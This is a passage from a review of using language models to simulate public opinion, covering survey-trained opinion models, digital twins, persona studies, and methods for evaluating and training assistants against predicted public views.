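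More training data would improve accuracy, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the improvement from the full set. Suh and colleagues estimate, by extending the trend, that a training set 25 times larger would reduce Mistral 7B's error to 0.07. Collecting the extra data from new Pew questions would take more than 60 years, at about 20 surveys a year and 60 usable questions per survey.

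Suh and colleagues built the model to help pollsters pilot a questionnaire, decide which groups to sample more heavily, and test their analysis before the real survey. They did not propose it as a replacement for respondents. A pollster misled by a pilot finds out when the real answers come in, but a developer who uses predictions in place of the public may never collect real answers. Pew is more cautious and does not use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion, according to Deane (2026) in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*.

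In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained models in a similar way to predict the distribution of answers in whole countries. Training brought the predictions closer to the real distributions, but they were still less accurate on questions the models had not seen.

### Getting the total right and the groups wrong

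A model can have a small average distance from groups' actual answers and still fail seriously by predicting no differences between the groups. Groups within a country agree about a lot, so a model that predicts the national split for every group will be fairly close to most of them.

In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training on shares can produce a model much like this. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 174 questions from two Pew polls and tested it on 65 questions from a third. They measured distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL. They also correlated the groups' predicted departures from the overall result with the real ones. A correlation of 1 means the predictions match the pattern of real group differences, and 0 means they are unrelated to it.

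| Results on new questions | Distance | Correlation of group differences |
|---|---|---|
| Real overall split for every group | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3-4B without training | 0.120 | 0.231 |
| Trained on shares with the KL loss | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| Trained with the new reward | 0.088 | 0.328 |

Training with the KL loss cut the distance by about three-quarters but removed most of the group pattern that the untrained model had. Distance alone is a poor guide, because predicting no group differences (first row) gave the lowest distance.

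In the new method, the model answers as one real respondent at a time, eight times per question. It gets a point each time it gives that person's actual answer. It also gets a bonus for an answer it has recently been giving less often than real members of one of the person's groups did, or a penalty for one it has been giving more often. The bonus or penalty equals the difference between the two shares. For example, if 30% of Republicans chose an answer and the model has been choosing it half the time when simulating Republicans, it loses 0.2 points each time it gives that answer again. For answers on an ordered scale, the method uses a cumulative version of the same idea.

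The penalty is necessary because rewarding correct individual answers favours giving the majority's answer every time. If a group splits 80–20, a model that does this is right 80% of the time, while one that gives each answer as often as real people do is right only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The combined reward produced the best group pattern, but its distance was nearly three times that of KL training, which is a serious drawback for a developer who needs accurate shares.

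Suh and colleagues had found that their own model did respond to the group in the prompt. Real people with similar levels of education tend to answer alike, and the trained 7B model reproduced this pattern, even for four education levels missing from its training data, while the untrained model did not. So training on answer shares doesn't always flatten group differences. Ma and colleagues used far fewer questions, a single small model and answers without survey weights, any of which might explain why their results differed. Still, a developer can't infer from a low average distance that a model reproduces group differences accurately.

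### A European model, and Claude without survey training

Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, avoids part of this problem by giving the model the national result for a question and having it predict only how far a group departs from that result. For example, if 50% of a country's adults want a broad expansion of car-free streets, and the model predicts that support is 15 points lower among pensioners, its estimate for pensioners is 35%.

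Imam trained an open model on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 European countries, roughly 170 times as many as SubPOP contains. These results come from official statistics and surveys of behavior as well as opinion polls. Imam founded Bineric AI, which sells a simulation platform built on the trained model. Imam has not released the trained model, its training data or the names of the sources, so outsiders cannot reproduce the findings exactly.

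A strength of the study is its baseline, a simple statistical model that Imam chose before training. It takes the national figure and adds the group's typical difference from it on earlier questions with the same answer format. On 278 held-out questions, the language model's average total variation distance was 0.0449, compared with 0.0509 for the statistical model and 0.0556 for the national figure alone. The language model's error was 12% lower than the statistical model's, but the absolute gain was only 0.6 percentage points. The language model was more clearly ahead in predicting whether a group was above or below the national figure, which it got right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the statistical model.

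Imam then gave the same information, including the national figures, to two of Anthropic's general models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the average total variation distances when the prompts also included a few worked examples.

| | Imam's model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent polls from familiar survey series | 0.0608 | 0.0616 | 0.0607 |
| New questions | 0.0468 | 0.0369 | 0.0331 |

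The models tied on the familiar series. Claude was clearly more accurate on new questions, which are the ones a stand-in is meant to answer. Opus 5.5's error on them was 29% lower than that of the model trained for the task.

One possible explanation is that Claude's training data included some of the results. Imam also tested the models on surveys carried out after the release of the open model that the European model is built on. The Claude models scored between 0.0372 and 0.0388 on these surveys, against 0.0458 for Imam's, but Claude's training data may run later than that release. Most of the questions also repeated earlier ones, so they were a weak test of prediction. A baseline that reused each group's last known gap from the national figure scored 0.0405, which also beat Imam's model.

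These results cast doubt on whether developers need to train a model on surveys at all. SubPOP's advantage was over prompted models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 70 billion parameters, and it may not hold against current models. If a developer has a national figure and wants to know how groups differ, a strong general model now looks more accurate. A survey-trained model is still attractive to someone who doesn't want an assistant's maker to supply the stand-in for the public, or who wants to run the model on their own hardware. Imam's model can run on a single graphics processor with 32 GB of memory.

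Surveys are still necessary despite Claude's success, because the national figure comes from one. That success suggests that survey data may be more useful when given to a strong model than when used to train a weaker one.

The European model's predictions also depend on whether it is given a reference estimate. In a trial about the planned closure of part of a metro line, a conventional formula predicted that 9.3% of affected riders would change their behavior. Given that figure as a reference, the model predicted 11.8%. Without a reference, it predicted 45%, and its prediction barely changed with the length of the delay, so it is not much use for predicting how riders will respond. The closure has not happened yet, so the true figure is unknown.

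### General models answering as people

Most tests of prompted simulation give the model no survey results to start from. Researchers describe a person to the model, ask how that person would answer, and add up the answers of many simulated people.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, created 640 Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Each had a written life story as well as a demographic profile. The personas chose between two positions on eight policy questions, and Jang and colleagues compared the results with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each. These are four of the results for OpenAI's GPT-6-sol:

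| Position | Personas choosing it | Real respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible work, over higher parental-leave pay | 100% | 61% |
| Easier housing loans, over reserved homes for families | 98% | 53% |
| Tax breaks for families, over cash support | 11% | 56% |
| Environmental penalties, over voluntary efforts | 43% | 54% |

Across all eight questions, GPT-6-sol was off by an average of 31 percentage points. Five other models, including versions of Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, were off by 23 to 31 points. When the surveys showed one demographic group favouring a position more than another, GPT-6-sol's personas matched that order in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and showed a tie in 10, which is no better than chance.

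Adding a life story to the personas did not make them more accurate. The average error was 41 points with no persona, 39 when the model was told it was a Korean citizen, 30 when it was also given a sex, age, education and region, and 31 when the life story was added. The errors were also large for Americans, with 256 personas off by an average of 33 points on five questions from Pew surveys. All of these personas favoured stricter environmental regulation, compared with 61% of real respondents.

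The personas also resembled each other far more than real people do. Jang and colleagues asked for a first and second choice on questions with eight or nine options. Two GPT-6-sol personas picked the same pair 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region.

In a further test they built 498 simulated people from the records of real respondents, whom organisers had surveyed before a 2017 public consultation on two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, 57% of the real respondents wanted construction to resume, while the six models' estimates ranged from 29% to 89%. When two groups clearly differed, though, the models usually identified the more supportive one. This may be because these profiles included the person's political party, which in many countries predicts opinions on nuclear power much better than age or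 sex does.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is more specific than a demographic persona. The 2025 paper *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* describes it as a language model given rich information about one particular person so that it mimics that person. The best-known study used interviews with more than 1,000 people and reported 85% relative accuracy on the General Social Survey. Relative accuracy is the share of a person's answers that the twin matches, divided by the share that the person repeats when asked again. If people repeat 80% of their answers two weeks later, a score of 85% means that the twin matches 68% of their answers.

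A model that matches individuals' answers fairly often can still get the overall percentages wrong, because its errors may all lean in the same direction. Pew tested this in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

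*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a study by the polling firm Verasight, found that accuracy depended heavily on the question. A twin system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Increasing the number of twins from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger sample reduces random error but not a bias that all the twins share.

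THESEUS was less accurate for party groups, with errors of 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. Verasight says this is because the model pulls every group towards an even split, the opposite of the exaggeration Pew found.

Researchers at Prolific, another survey company, compared the answers of 996 Americans with simulated answers from models given anything from no personal information to full interview transcripts. They concluded that simulation suits exploratory research but cannot replace measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Verasight and Prolific both make money from human respondents, so they have as much reason to find fault with simulation as Imam has to praise it. But academic studies have reached similar conclusions.

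In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) asked three leading models to answer as members of different social groups and compared the results with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. Using the survey's average answer for every group was more accurate than using the models' answers. The models understated differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, which may reconcile the findings of Pew and Verasight. They were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

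### One assumption per country

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tried to find out which part of a persona most affects a model's answers. Wang used two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to simulate 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey, and asked each simulated respondent 42 questions.

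When the models were given only each person's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation across questions between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the name of the country raised it to 0.52. Adding education, income, politics and other details brought no consistent further gain. In every version, the models were almost useless at predicting how individuals within a country differed, in effect making nearly the same prediction for everyone there.

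On some questions the models even ranked the countries backwards. Most of the prompts gave only a numerical scale, such as 0 to 10, with no explanation of what each end meant. The reversal disappeared when Wang added a description of each end. A developer could easily conclude from an error like this that the model lacked information about Europe, when the wording of the prompt was the cause.

Wang also compared the simulation with an average of neighbouring countries' results, which needs no language model. The average predicted each country's level of opinion more accurately than any version of the simulation and ranked countries about as well. Larger models might do better, but they should have to beat this kind of baseline before anyone relies on them.

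### Why the results differ so much

Imam reports average errors of around 5 percentage points, while Jang and colleagues report errors of around 30, although both tested recent models. The units are comparable because, when a question has two possible answers, the total variation distance equals the gap in percentage points.

Part of the explanation is how the researchers queried the model. Suppose a model correctly estimates that any older resident of a city has a 60% chance of supporting a proposal. It can output 60–40 when prompted for the group's shares. But if it is prompted to answer as one older resident after another, and set to give its most probable answer, it will produce a yes every time, and the simulated poll will show 100% support. Jang and colleagues used that setting in their main test. When they instead sampled answers according to the model's probabilities, the average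 error was still 31 points, so the probabilities themselves must have been lopsided, as one would expect after training on human feedback.

Giving the model the national figure makes a bigger difference. Ratto found that prompted models did worse than the survey average. In Imam's test on surveys that postdated the open model, Claude did much better than the national average, with errors of 0.0372 to 0.0388 against 0.0506. The studies differ in their countries, questions and models, but the most important difference is probably that Claude was given the average. A model that has the right national figure only needs to estimate modest adjustments for each group, so a poor adjustment adds limited error. Without that figure, the model has to estimate it too, which causes most of the 30-point errors.

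Answers to familiar questions are also easier to predict. Thousands of published polls report the US president's approval rating, so a model can come close by repeating figures from its training data. It can't do this for questions that pollsters have rarely asked.

Researchers have tested opinion models against very different baselines. Suh and colleagues compared their model with a uniform guess and with other language models. Ratto used the survey average, Imam used a statistical model, and Wang used the neighbouring countries, all of which are much harder to beat. Comparing SubPOP's predictions with the real national split would show whether its predictions for separate groups add anything to a good prediction for the country as a whole, though it would be an unfair test of forecasting because nobody has that split for a new question.

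### Which errors training reduces

The evidence that survey training corrects a model's errors is strongest for near-unanimous answers. Training on the full distribution of survey responses directly penalizes a model for putting all its probability on one option. Suh and colleagues showed that this training spreads out the answers of a chat model that had favoured a single option letter. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, it removed most of the distance between the model's answers and the real distributions.

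Training can also make accuracy more even between groups. Before training, the small Llama model in the SubPOP study was at a distance of 0.196 from Republicans and 0.172 from Democrats. Afterwards the distances were 0.105 and 0.099. This is promising given Pew's finding about Republicans, although Pew tested digital twins and Suh and colleagues tested direct predictions of shares. The study provides less evidence about the disadvantage Ratto found for people with little education, because the untrained Llama model was already about as accurate for people who had not finished high school as for college graduates.

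It is still unclear whether training corrects exaggerated group differences. Imam's model predicts their direction well, and the SubPOP model responds to education in roughly the right way, but neither result shows that the differences are the right size. The correlation that Ma and colleagues used does not measure size, so a model that doubled every difference would get a perfect score. A direct test would compare the predicted gap between, say, Democrats and Republicans with the real gap on each question, and report how often the model overstates it. If training mainly pulls predictions towards the national average, it could remove the exaggeration but flatten real differences, and the average distance would still improve.

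SubPOP describes each group by a single trait, so its results do not show whether a model can predict the opinions of groups defined by several traits, such as female pensioners. A developer needs those predictions when combining groups to estimate the opinion of a whole population. Suh and colleagues list such combinations as an open question, along with changes in opinion over time.

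## Using the opinion model to evaluate an assistant

The simplest use of an opinion model is to measure how far an assistant's answers are from the public's, without changing the assistant.

### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its assistant favours one side in arguments about city streets. The developer writes a few hundred questions that no survey has asked, such as whether to allow delivery robots on car-free streets, and gives each one a fixed set of answers. The opinion model predicts what share of a city's adults, and of groups such as pensioners, would choose each answer. The developer then asks the assistant each question many times, counts its answers, and calculates the distance between the assistant's distribution of answers and the ones predicted for all adults and for each group.

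Santurkar and colleagues followed nearly the same steps in 2023, but with real Pew results instead of predictions. With predictions, a developer can cover subjects, places and groups that pollsters have not. New questions also prevent a model from scoring well by repeating published results from its training data. Bang, Kim and colleagues found a likely case of this in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), which tested 16 language models as predictors of public opinion. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was far more accurate on the General Social Survey, whose results are widely cited, than on any of the six other survey programmes.

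No well-known study has carried out the whole procedure with a survey-trained model. Suh and colleagues proposed their model for piloting surveys, and Wu and Bodhwani's review lists real survey results as the evidence for checking whether a model matches a population.

Comparisons with real surveys do continue. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, gave eleven models survey questions with no description of a respondent and compared their answers with real ones. These are the total variation distances for four of the models:

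| | Party preference | Immigration | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.542 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.589 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.483 | 0.128 | 0.342 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.475 | 0.578 | 0.173 |

The Qwen model was the closest of the eleven on religion and one of the furthest on immigration, so a developer can't infer much about one subject from results on another. Larger models were not consistently closer. Wang and colleagues did not use survey weights and left out respondents with incomplete records, so the figures measure distance from the remaining respondents, not from whole populations.

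### The stand-in's own error

A stand-in's predictions are partly wrong, which limits what the test can show. The developer wants to know d(A, P), the distance between the assistant and the public, but the test measures d(A, S), the distance between the assistant and the stand-in. The stand-in's error is d(S, P).

Total variation and Wasserstein distance both obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Going from the assistant to the public by way of the stand-in gives an upper limit:

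d(A, P) ≤ d(A, S) + d(S, P)

Going from the assistant to the stand-in by way of the public gives d(A, S) ≤ d(A, P) + d(S, P), which rearranges to a lower limit:

d(A, P) ≥ d(A, S) − d(S, P)

If an assistant is 0.15 from the opinion model, and the model is 0.10 from the public (roughly the error of the SubPOP models), then by the triangle inequality the assistant is between 0.05 and 0.25 from the public. All three distances must use the same measure and answer scale. KL divergence can't be used because it doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

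An assistant's distance from the public can be smaller or larger than its distance from the stand-in's prediction, by as much as the prediction's own error. Suppose the stand-in predicts that 60% of residents would allow the robots, but only 50% would. An assistant that favours the robots 45% of the time is 15 percentage points from the prediction but 5 from the public. One that favours them 75% of the time is also 15 points from the prediction, but 25 from the public.

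The limits also hold for averages, as long as all three distances are averaged over the same questions. The figure of 0.10 comes from questions that pollsters have already asked, and the stand-in may do worse on new ones. Polling the public on a random sample of the new questions would give the developer a more relevant figure. An average can also hide very large errors. In the tests by Bang and colleagues, the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. A range of 0.05 to 0.25 may therefore be reasonable for the average over a large set of similar questions, but the distance on any one question could fall outside it.

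### What the test can decide

A stand-in with an error of 0.10 can easily detect large gaps. If the assistant favours the robots 99% of the time and the stand-in predicts 60%, the distance is 0.39 and the true gap is at least 0.29. Nearly two-thirds of the distances that Wang and colleagues measured were larger than 0.39, so such a stand-in would be accurate enough to expose many current problems.

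The opinion model would not be accurate enough to show that an assistant closely matches the public, because an assistant that agreed perfectly with the model would still differ from the public as much as the model does.

Ranking two assistants is harder than detecting a large gap. With an error of up to 0.10, the distances alone guarantee the right order only if they differ by more than 0.20, because the assistant that looks closer could be 0.10 further away than measured and the other 0.10 nearer. When the distances differ by less, the assistants' answers can sometimes still determine the order. If the stand-in predicts 60% support and is off by at most 10 points, real support is between 50% and 70%. Two assistants that favour the robots 75% and 80% of the time are both above that range, so the second must be further from the public, even though the distances differ by only 0.05.

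Claims that an assistant favours one group need the same care. If its answers are 0.15 from the prediction for Democrats and 0.20 from the prediction for Republicans, prediction errors of 0.10 for each party could easily mean that the assistant is actually closer to Republicans.

An opinion model can also be wrong about which answer is most popular even when its distance from the real responses is small. *RADIUS* (Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) recreated the country-level opinion model of Cao and colleagues and checked it against real responses. On 21.4% of questions, the total variation distance was below 0.3 but the model put the wrong answer first, even when any answer statistically tied for first counted as correct. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant sides with the majority should therefore check how often the stand-in identifies the majority correctly.

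If an assistant is supposed to present several views, the developer needs to know whether its replies include every view with enough support. Moderate errors in the stand-in's predictions do less harm here. Suppose the stand-in predicts that 30% of residents would allow robots only at night, and the total variation distance on that question is at most 0.10. No answer's share can be off by more than that distance, so real support is at least 20%. If the developer has set a minimum of 10%, the reply should include that view. A view with predicted support of 8% could be above or below the minimum. The stand-in also can't reveal a view that the developer forgot to list among the answers.

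Agreement between two stand-ins is weak evidence that either is accurate. When the best model tested by Bang and colleagues was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Shared errors are a particular problem when a user asks an assistant to speak for a group, because the assistant is then also predicting the group's opinion. If the assistant and the stand-in both put pensioners' support at 60% and it is really 45%, the measured distance between them is zero. Bang and colleagues did not test survey-trained models, whose errors may be less similar. But developers build those models from general language models that have learned from much of the same text.

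### Getting a distribution out of the assistant

All of this assumes that the developer knows the assistant's distribution. In fact the result depends on how the developer asks for it.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of getting a model's distribution of answers: reading off the probability it gave to each answer letter, having it write out a sequence of 30 answers, and asking it to state the percentages directly. The table shows the average total variation distance between the models' answers and real people's when the models answered on behalf of particular groups.

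| | Letter probabilities | Sequence of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |

Giving every answer an equal share would have scored 0.363. GPT-4 did much worse than that by the first method and much better by the third. Its best and worst scores differ by 0.32, three times the error assumed for the stand-in above. Meister and colleagues found the same problem in a simpler experiment, in which they told models the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The letter probabilities were badly off, even though the prompt contained the right figure. The other two methods came much closer.

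Asking for percentages is sensible when a general model serves as the stand-in. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that stated percentages are more accurate than simulating individuals or using letter probabilities. But they can't be used to evaluate the assistant, because they measure what it predicts about other people. An assistant could correctly estimate that 60% of residents would allow the robots and still tell every user who asked that the robots should be allowed. To find out what users see, the developer has to collect many full replies, each from a separate conversation.

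Users also rarely ask multiple-choice questions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters with a questionnaire of 62 political statements, offering four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. When they did not insist on a choice, all ten models often failed to pick an option, and some never picked one. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an option, 63% gave arguments for both sides.

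They then told two of the models to take a clear stance, either by choosing an option or in free text such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the statements when choosing an option but mostly disagreed with the same 19 in free text. A small Mistral model did the same with 23 statements. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) warns that multiple-choice questions can produce acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. This could explain why the reversals all went in one direction.

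*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the questionnaire by citing evidence that models lean the same way across different political tests. That consistency may be enough to place a model broadly on the left or right, but a comparison with an opinion model needs more because it depends on the answers to individual questions.

Replies that take no side also complicate the evaluation. Suppose an assistant gives a balanced reply 95 times out of 100 and favors the robots the other five times. Counting only the replies that take a side would show 100% support for the robots, while forcing the assistant to choose would measure behavior that users seldom see. It seems better to report the share of balanced replies separately and check what range of views they cover.

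The order of the answer options can change the result. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and found that the position and letter of an answer strongly affected how often the models chose it. When they averaged over different orders, each option tended to get an equal share of the models' answers, whatever the question. This can make a model falsely appear to resemble groups whose opinions are evenly divided, as can also happen with reward models.

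The newest models in that study were from the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation, so current assistants may be much less sensitive to order. Testing both orders takes little effort, though. If an assistant favours the robots 70% of the time when that option comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average of 55% is a fairer estimate than either figure. A 30-point swing also suggests that the assistant has no stable answer to compare with the public's.

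### Stated values and actions

Psychologists use the term value–action gap for a mismatch between what people say they value and what they do. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, for a similar mismatch. The models were asked whether they agreed with 56 values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria, and then to choose between two descriptions of behavior, one expressing the value and one going against it. GPT-4o mini was the most consistent on the main measure, but its two responses still conflicted in 15.5% of cases. Several models were less consistent in African and Asian settings than in North American and European ones.

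Part of such a gap can come from the answer format. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models twice, first by asking which of two values mattered more, for many pairs, and then from the model's choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When both parts forced a choice, the two rankings for the largest Llama 3.1 model had a correlation of about 0.2. Allowing "equal preference" or "depends" in the first part raised it to about 0.7, because weak preferences no longer affected the ranking. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, many models seldom took a side, and their correlations fell to around zero or below. A developer could make the same model look consistent or inconsistent by changing the answer options.

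Both studies still asked models to choose between written options rather than observing them book travel or send messages for a user. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tests models authorized to make purchases, and argues that their stated positions predict such behavior less well than one might hope. An assistant could give a balanced account of car-free streets and then plan every trip by car, and comparing its opinions with the public's would not reveal this. A developer could instead use the opinion model to predict what people would want an agent to do by default, and compare the prediction with a log of what the agent did. Past surveys probably contain few questions about what agents should do, so the predictions would need checking with real people.

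### Correcting the stand-in with human ratings

When a test is too large for real people to judge in full, they can still check part of it. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, combines predictions for every case with human answers for a few, and uses the human answers to estimate how wrong the predictions are.

Suppose a developer wants to know how much of the public would approve of an assistant's replies to 1,000 prompts on contested subjects. The stand-in predicts an average approval of 60%. The developer picks 100 of the prompts at random and has a representative sample of people rate the replies to them. For these 100, the stand-in's average is 61% and the people's is 54%, so the stand-in is 7 points too high. Subtracting 7 from the original 60 gives a corrected estimate of 53%. In symbols:

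estimate = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

Here f is the approval the stand-in predicts for a reply, and Y is the approval people give it. The first sum covers all N = 1,000 prompts, and the second covers the n = 100 whose replies people rated. The human ratings alone would have given 54%. The corrected figure is a point lower because, judging by the stand-in's predictions, the replies to those 100 prompts happened to be slightly more popular than those in the full set.

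*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) explains that the stand-in can be badly biased without biasing the result, because the second sum removes the bias on average. This depends on selecting the prompts at random. If the developer had picked 100 uncontroversial prompts on which the stand-in was only 2 points too high, the corrected estimate would have been 58%, and the developer could not have detected the mistake from the data. The raters also have to represent the public. If they are the usual contractors, the method corrects the stand-in towards the contractors' views.

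Some uncertainty remains because the developer estimates the correction from a sample. The 95% margin is about 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the stand-in's errors across prompts and n is the number of rated prompts. With 100 rated prompts and an s of 15 points, the result is 53% give or take about 3 points. If people's approval varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin from the human ratings alone would be about 4 points. The stand-in therefore makes 100 rated prompts as informative as (20/15)² × 100, or about 178, would be without it. But if the stand-in's errors vary more than approval does, including its predictions in this way makes the estimate less precise, and the developer should use the human ratings alone.

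Gains in real surveys have been smaller. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions about opinions and health from two large US surveys. Statistical models trained on survey answers made estimates of averages as precise as a sample 7% to 12% larger would, and language models helped less. At that rate, 100 rated prompts would give the precision of 107 to 112. But Wei and Zhu were predicting individual people's answers, and the average approval of a reply may be easier to predict.

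The developer could also fine-tune the stand-in on some of the human answers before correcting it. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) combines fine-tuning with this kind of correction and reports reducing bias to within 5% with as few as 100 human responses. The developer shouldn't use the same answers for both steps, because the stand-in will look unusually accurate on answers it was trained on, which would make the correction too small.

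A stand-in's estimate that is 7 points too high overall might be 2 points too high for Democrats and 12 for Republicans, so the developer needs enough raters from both parties to correct each party's figure. These corrections also don't make predictions for individual prompts any more accurate.

For a single important question, the developer can combine the prediction with a small poll. Bang and colleagues describe a model as worth r respondents if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as the answers of r randomly chosen people. On polls taken after the models' training, the 16 models were worth between 7 and 49. Suppose a stand-in is worth 30 and the developer polls 50 people, of whom 48% would allow the robots, while the stand-in predicts 60%. The best weighting treats the prediction as 30 extra respondents:

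(50 × 48% + 30 × 60%) / 80 = 52.5%

Over many questions, this method is as accurate as polling 80 people. Unlike prediction-powered inference, it leaves part of the stand-in's bias in the estimate, so it is risky on subjects where the stand-in is known to be weak.

Bang and colleagues also measured how much a model's predictions for groups improve when it has the overall result, as Claude did in Imam's tests. Claude Fable 5.2's predictions for groups in a weekly US poll were as accurate as a survey of 27 group members without the poll's overall result in the prompt, and as accurate as a survey of 163 with it. A developer who wants to compare an assistant with twenty groups may therefore get more from one good general poll on each question than from a small poll of each group.

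## Using the opinion model to train an assistant

A developer that finds a gap between its assistant and the public can try to close it by training. It can fine-tune the assistant on survey response distributions, much as Suh and colleagues trained their opinion model. Or it can keep the opinion model separate and use its predictions to score the assistant's replies, in place of the usual reward model trained on raters' comparisons.

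### Fine-tuning the assistant on response distributions

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a small chat model, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, on 70% of the OpinionQA questions. The average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.22 over the whole dataset before training, and 0.13 on unseen questions afterward.

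Part of that gain has little to do with opinions. Jo reduced the original model's distance to 0.17 by adjusting only its temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over the answers. So more than half of the improvement could come from making the model less confident in general, and the drop from 0.17 to 0.13 is a better estimate of what training taught it about opinions. Choosing the best temperature separately for each question reduced the distance to 0.11, but this requires already knowing the survey result.

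Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on others. The distance fell for all but one combination of topics. Training on COVID-19 or politics helped most with questions about trust in institutions, and training on AI and technology companies helped most with questions about social media and online dating. Some of this improvement may again come from lower confidence, which would help on every topic.

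After the training, the model did worse in almost all of the 15 subjects Jo reports from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. This is a problem because an assistant should be able to represent disagreement about issues like car-free streets without becoming less certain about subjects like chemistry. Jo suspects that training on answer letters made the model less certain about letters in general, including when only one answer is right.

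Jo then asked both versions eight open questions, including what they thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare, and collected 100 replies to each. The two versions' replies showed no noticeable difference. This is reassuring about side effects, but it is a problem for this kind of training because the model's multiple-choice answers had moved towards the public's while its conversation, which is mostly what users see, had not.

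Conversation did change when Jo trained the same model on answers from *Family Feud*, a US game show in which contestants guess what 100 people said. The model cut off about one story in three and told the set-up of a joke without the punchline. The training answers were only a few words long, so the model had probably learned to stop early, and full-length training replies might avoid the problem. Its MMLU results improved this time, though Jo could only guess why. These results come from one very small model, but a developer would be wise to retest an assistant's other abilities after any training of this kind.

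### An opinion is not a preference between replies

Using the opinion model to score replies instead requires another step, because surveys don't contain assistant replies. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 20% of residents want to keep current access. When one of them asks an assistant about the car-free streets, they might like a reply that argues for current access, but they might also prefer a neutral summary, the best case for the other side, or the date of the council meeting. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) point out a related limit in *Prompts to Proxies*: survey answers are stated preferences, not preferences that economists infer from people's choices.

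To train an assistant with an opinion model, someone has to specify a link, a rule that turns opinions into scores for replies. The simplest link scores a reply by the share of the group that holds the opinion the reply expresses.

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced an early and influential method that uses this link. It treats each survey answer as a possible reply and the share of a group that chose it as the group's preference score. It then trains a separate module to predict these scores for new questions from a few of the group's answers to other questions. With 15 to 20 example answers per group, the method was about 7% better than the next-best method on US groups and 8% better on countries.

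They proposed the module as a replacement for a reward model. A developer could use it in reinforcement learning, or use it to score several replies from an assistant and keep the highest-scoring one. But they tested it only on multiple-choice predictions and acknowledged that it still needed testing on long replies. The module's training data might show that 30% of a group chose "with exemptions", but not how the group would rate three paragraphs on the subject.

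Later researchers have tried other ways to make the reward depend on the group. The easiest is to specify which group an existing reward model should favour, but Yang found that this did not correct the model's bias, and that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate version of an assistant for each group and described the link in full.

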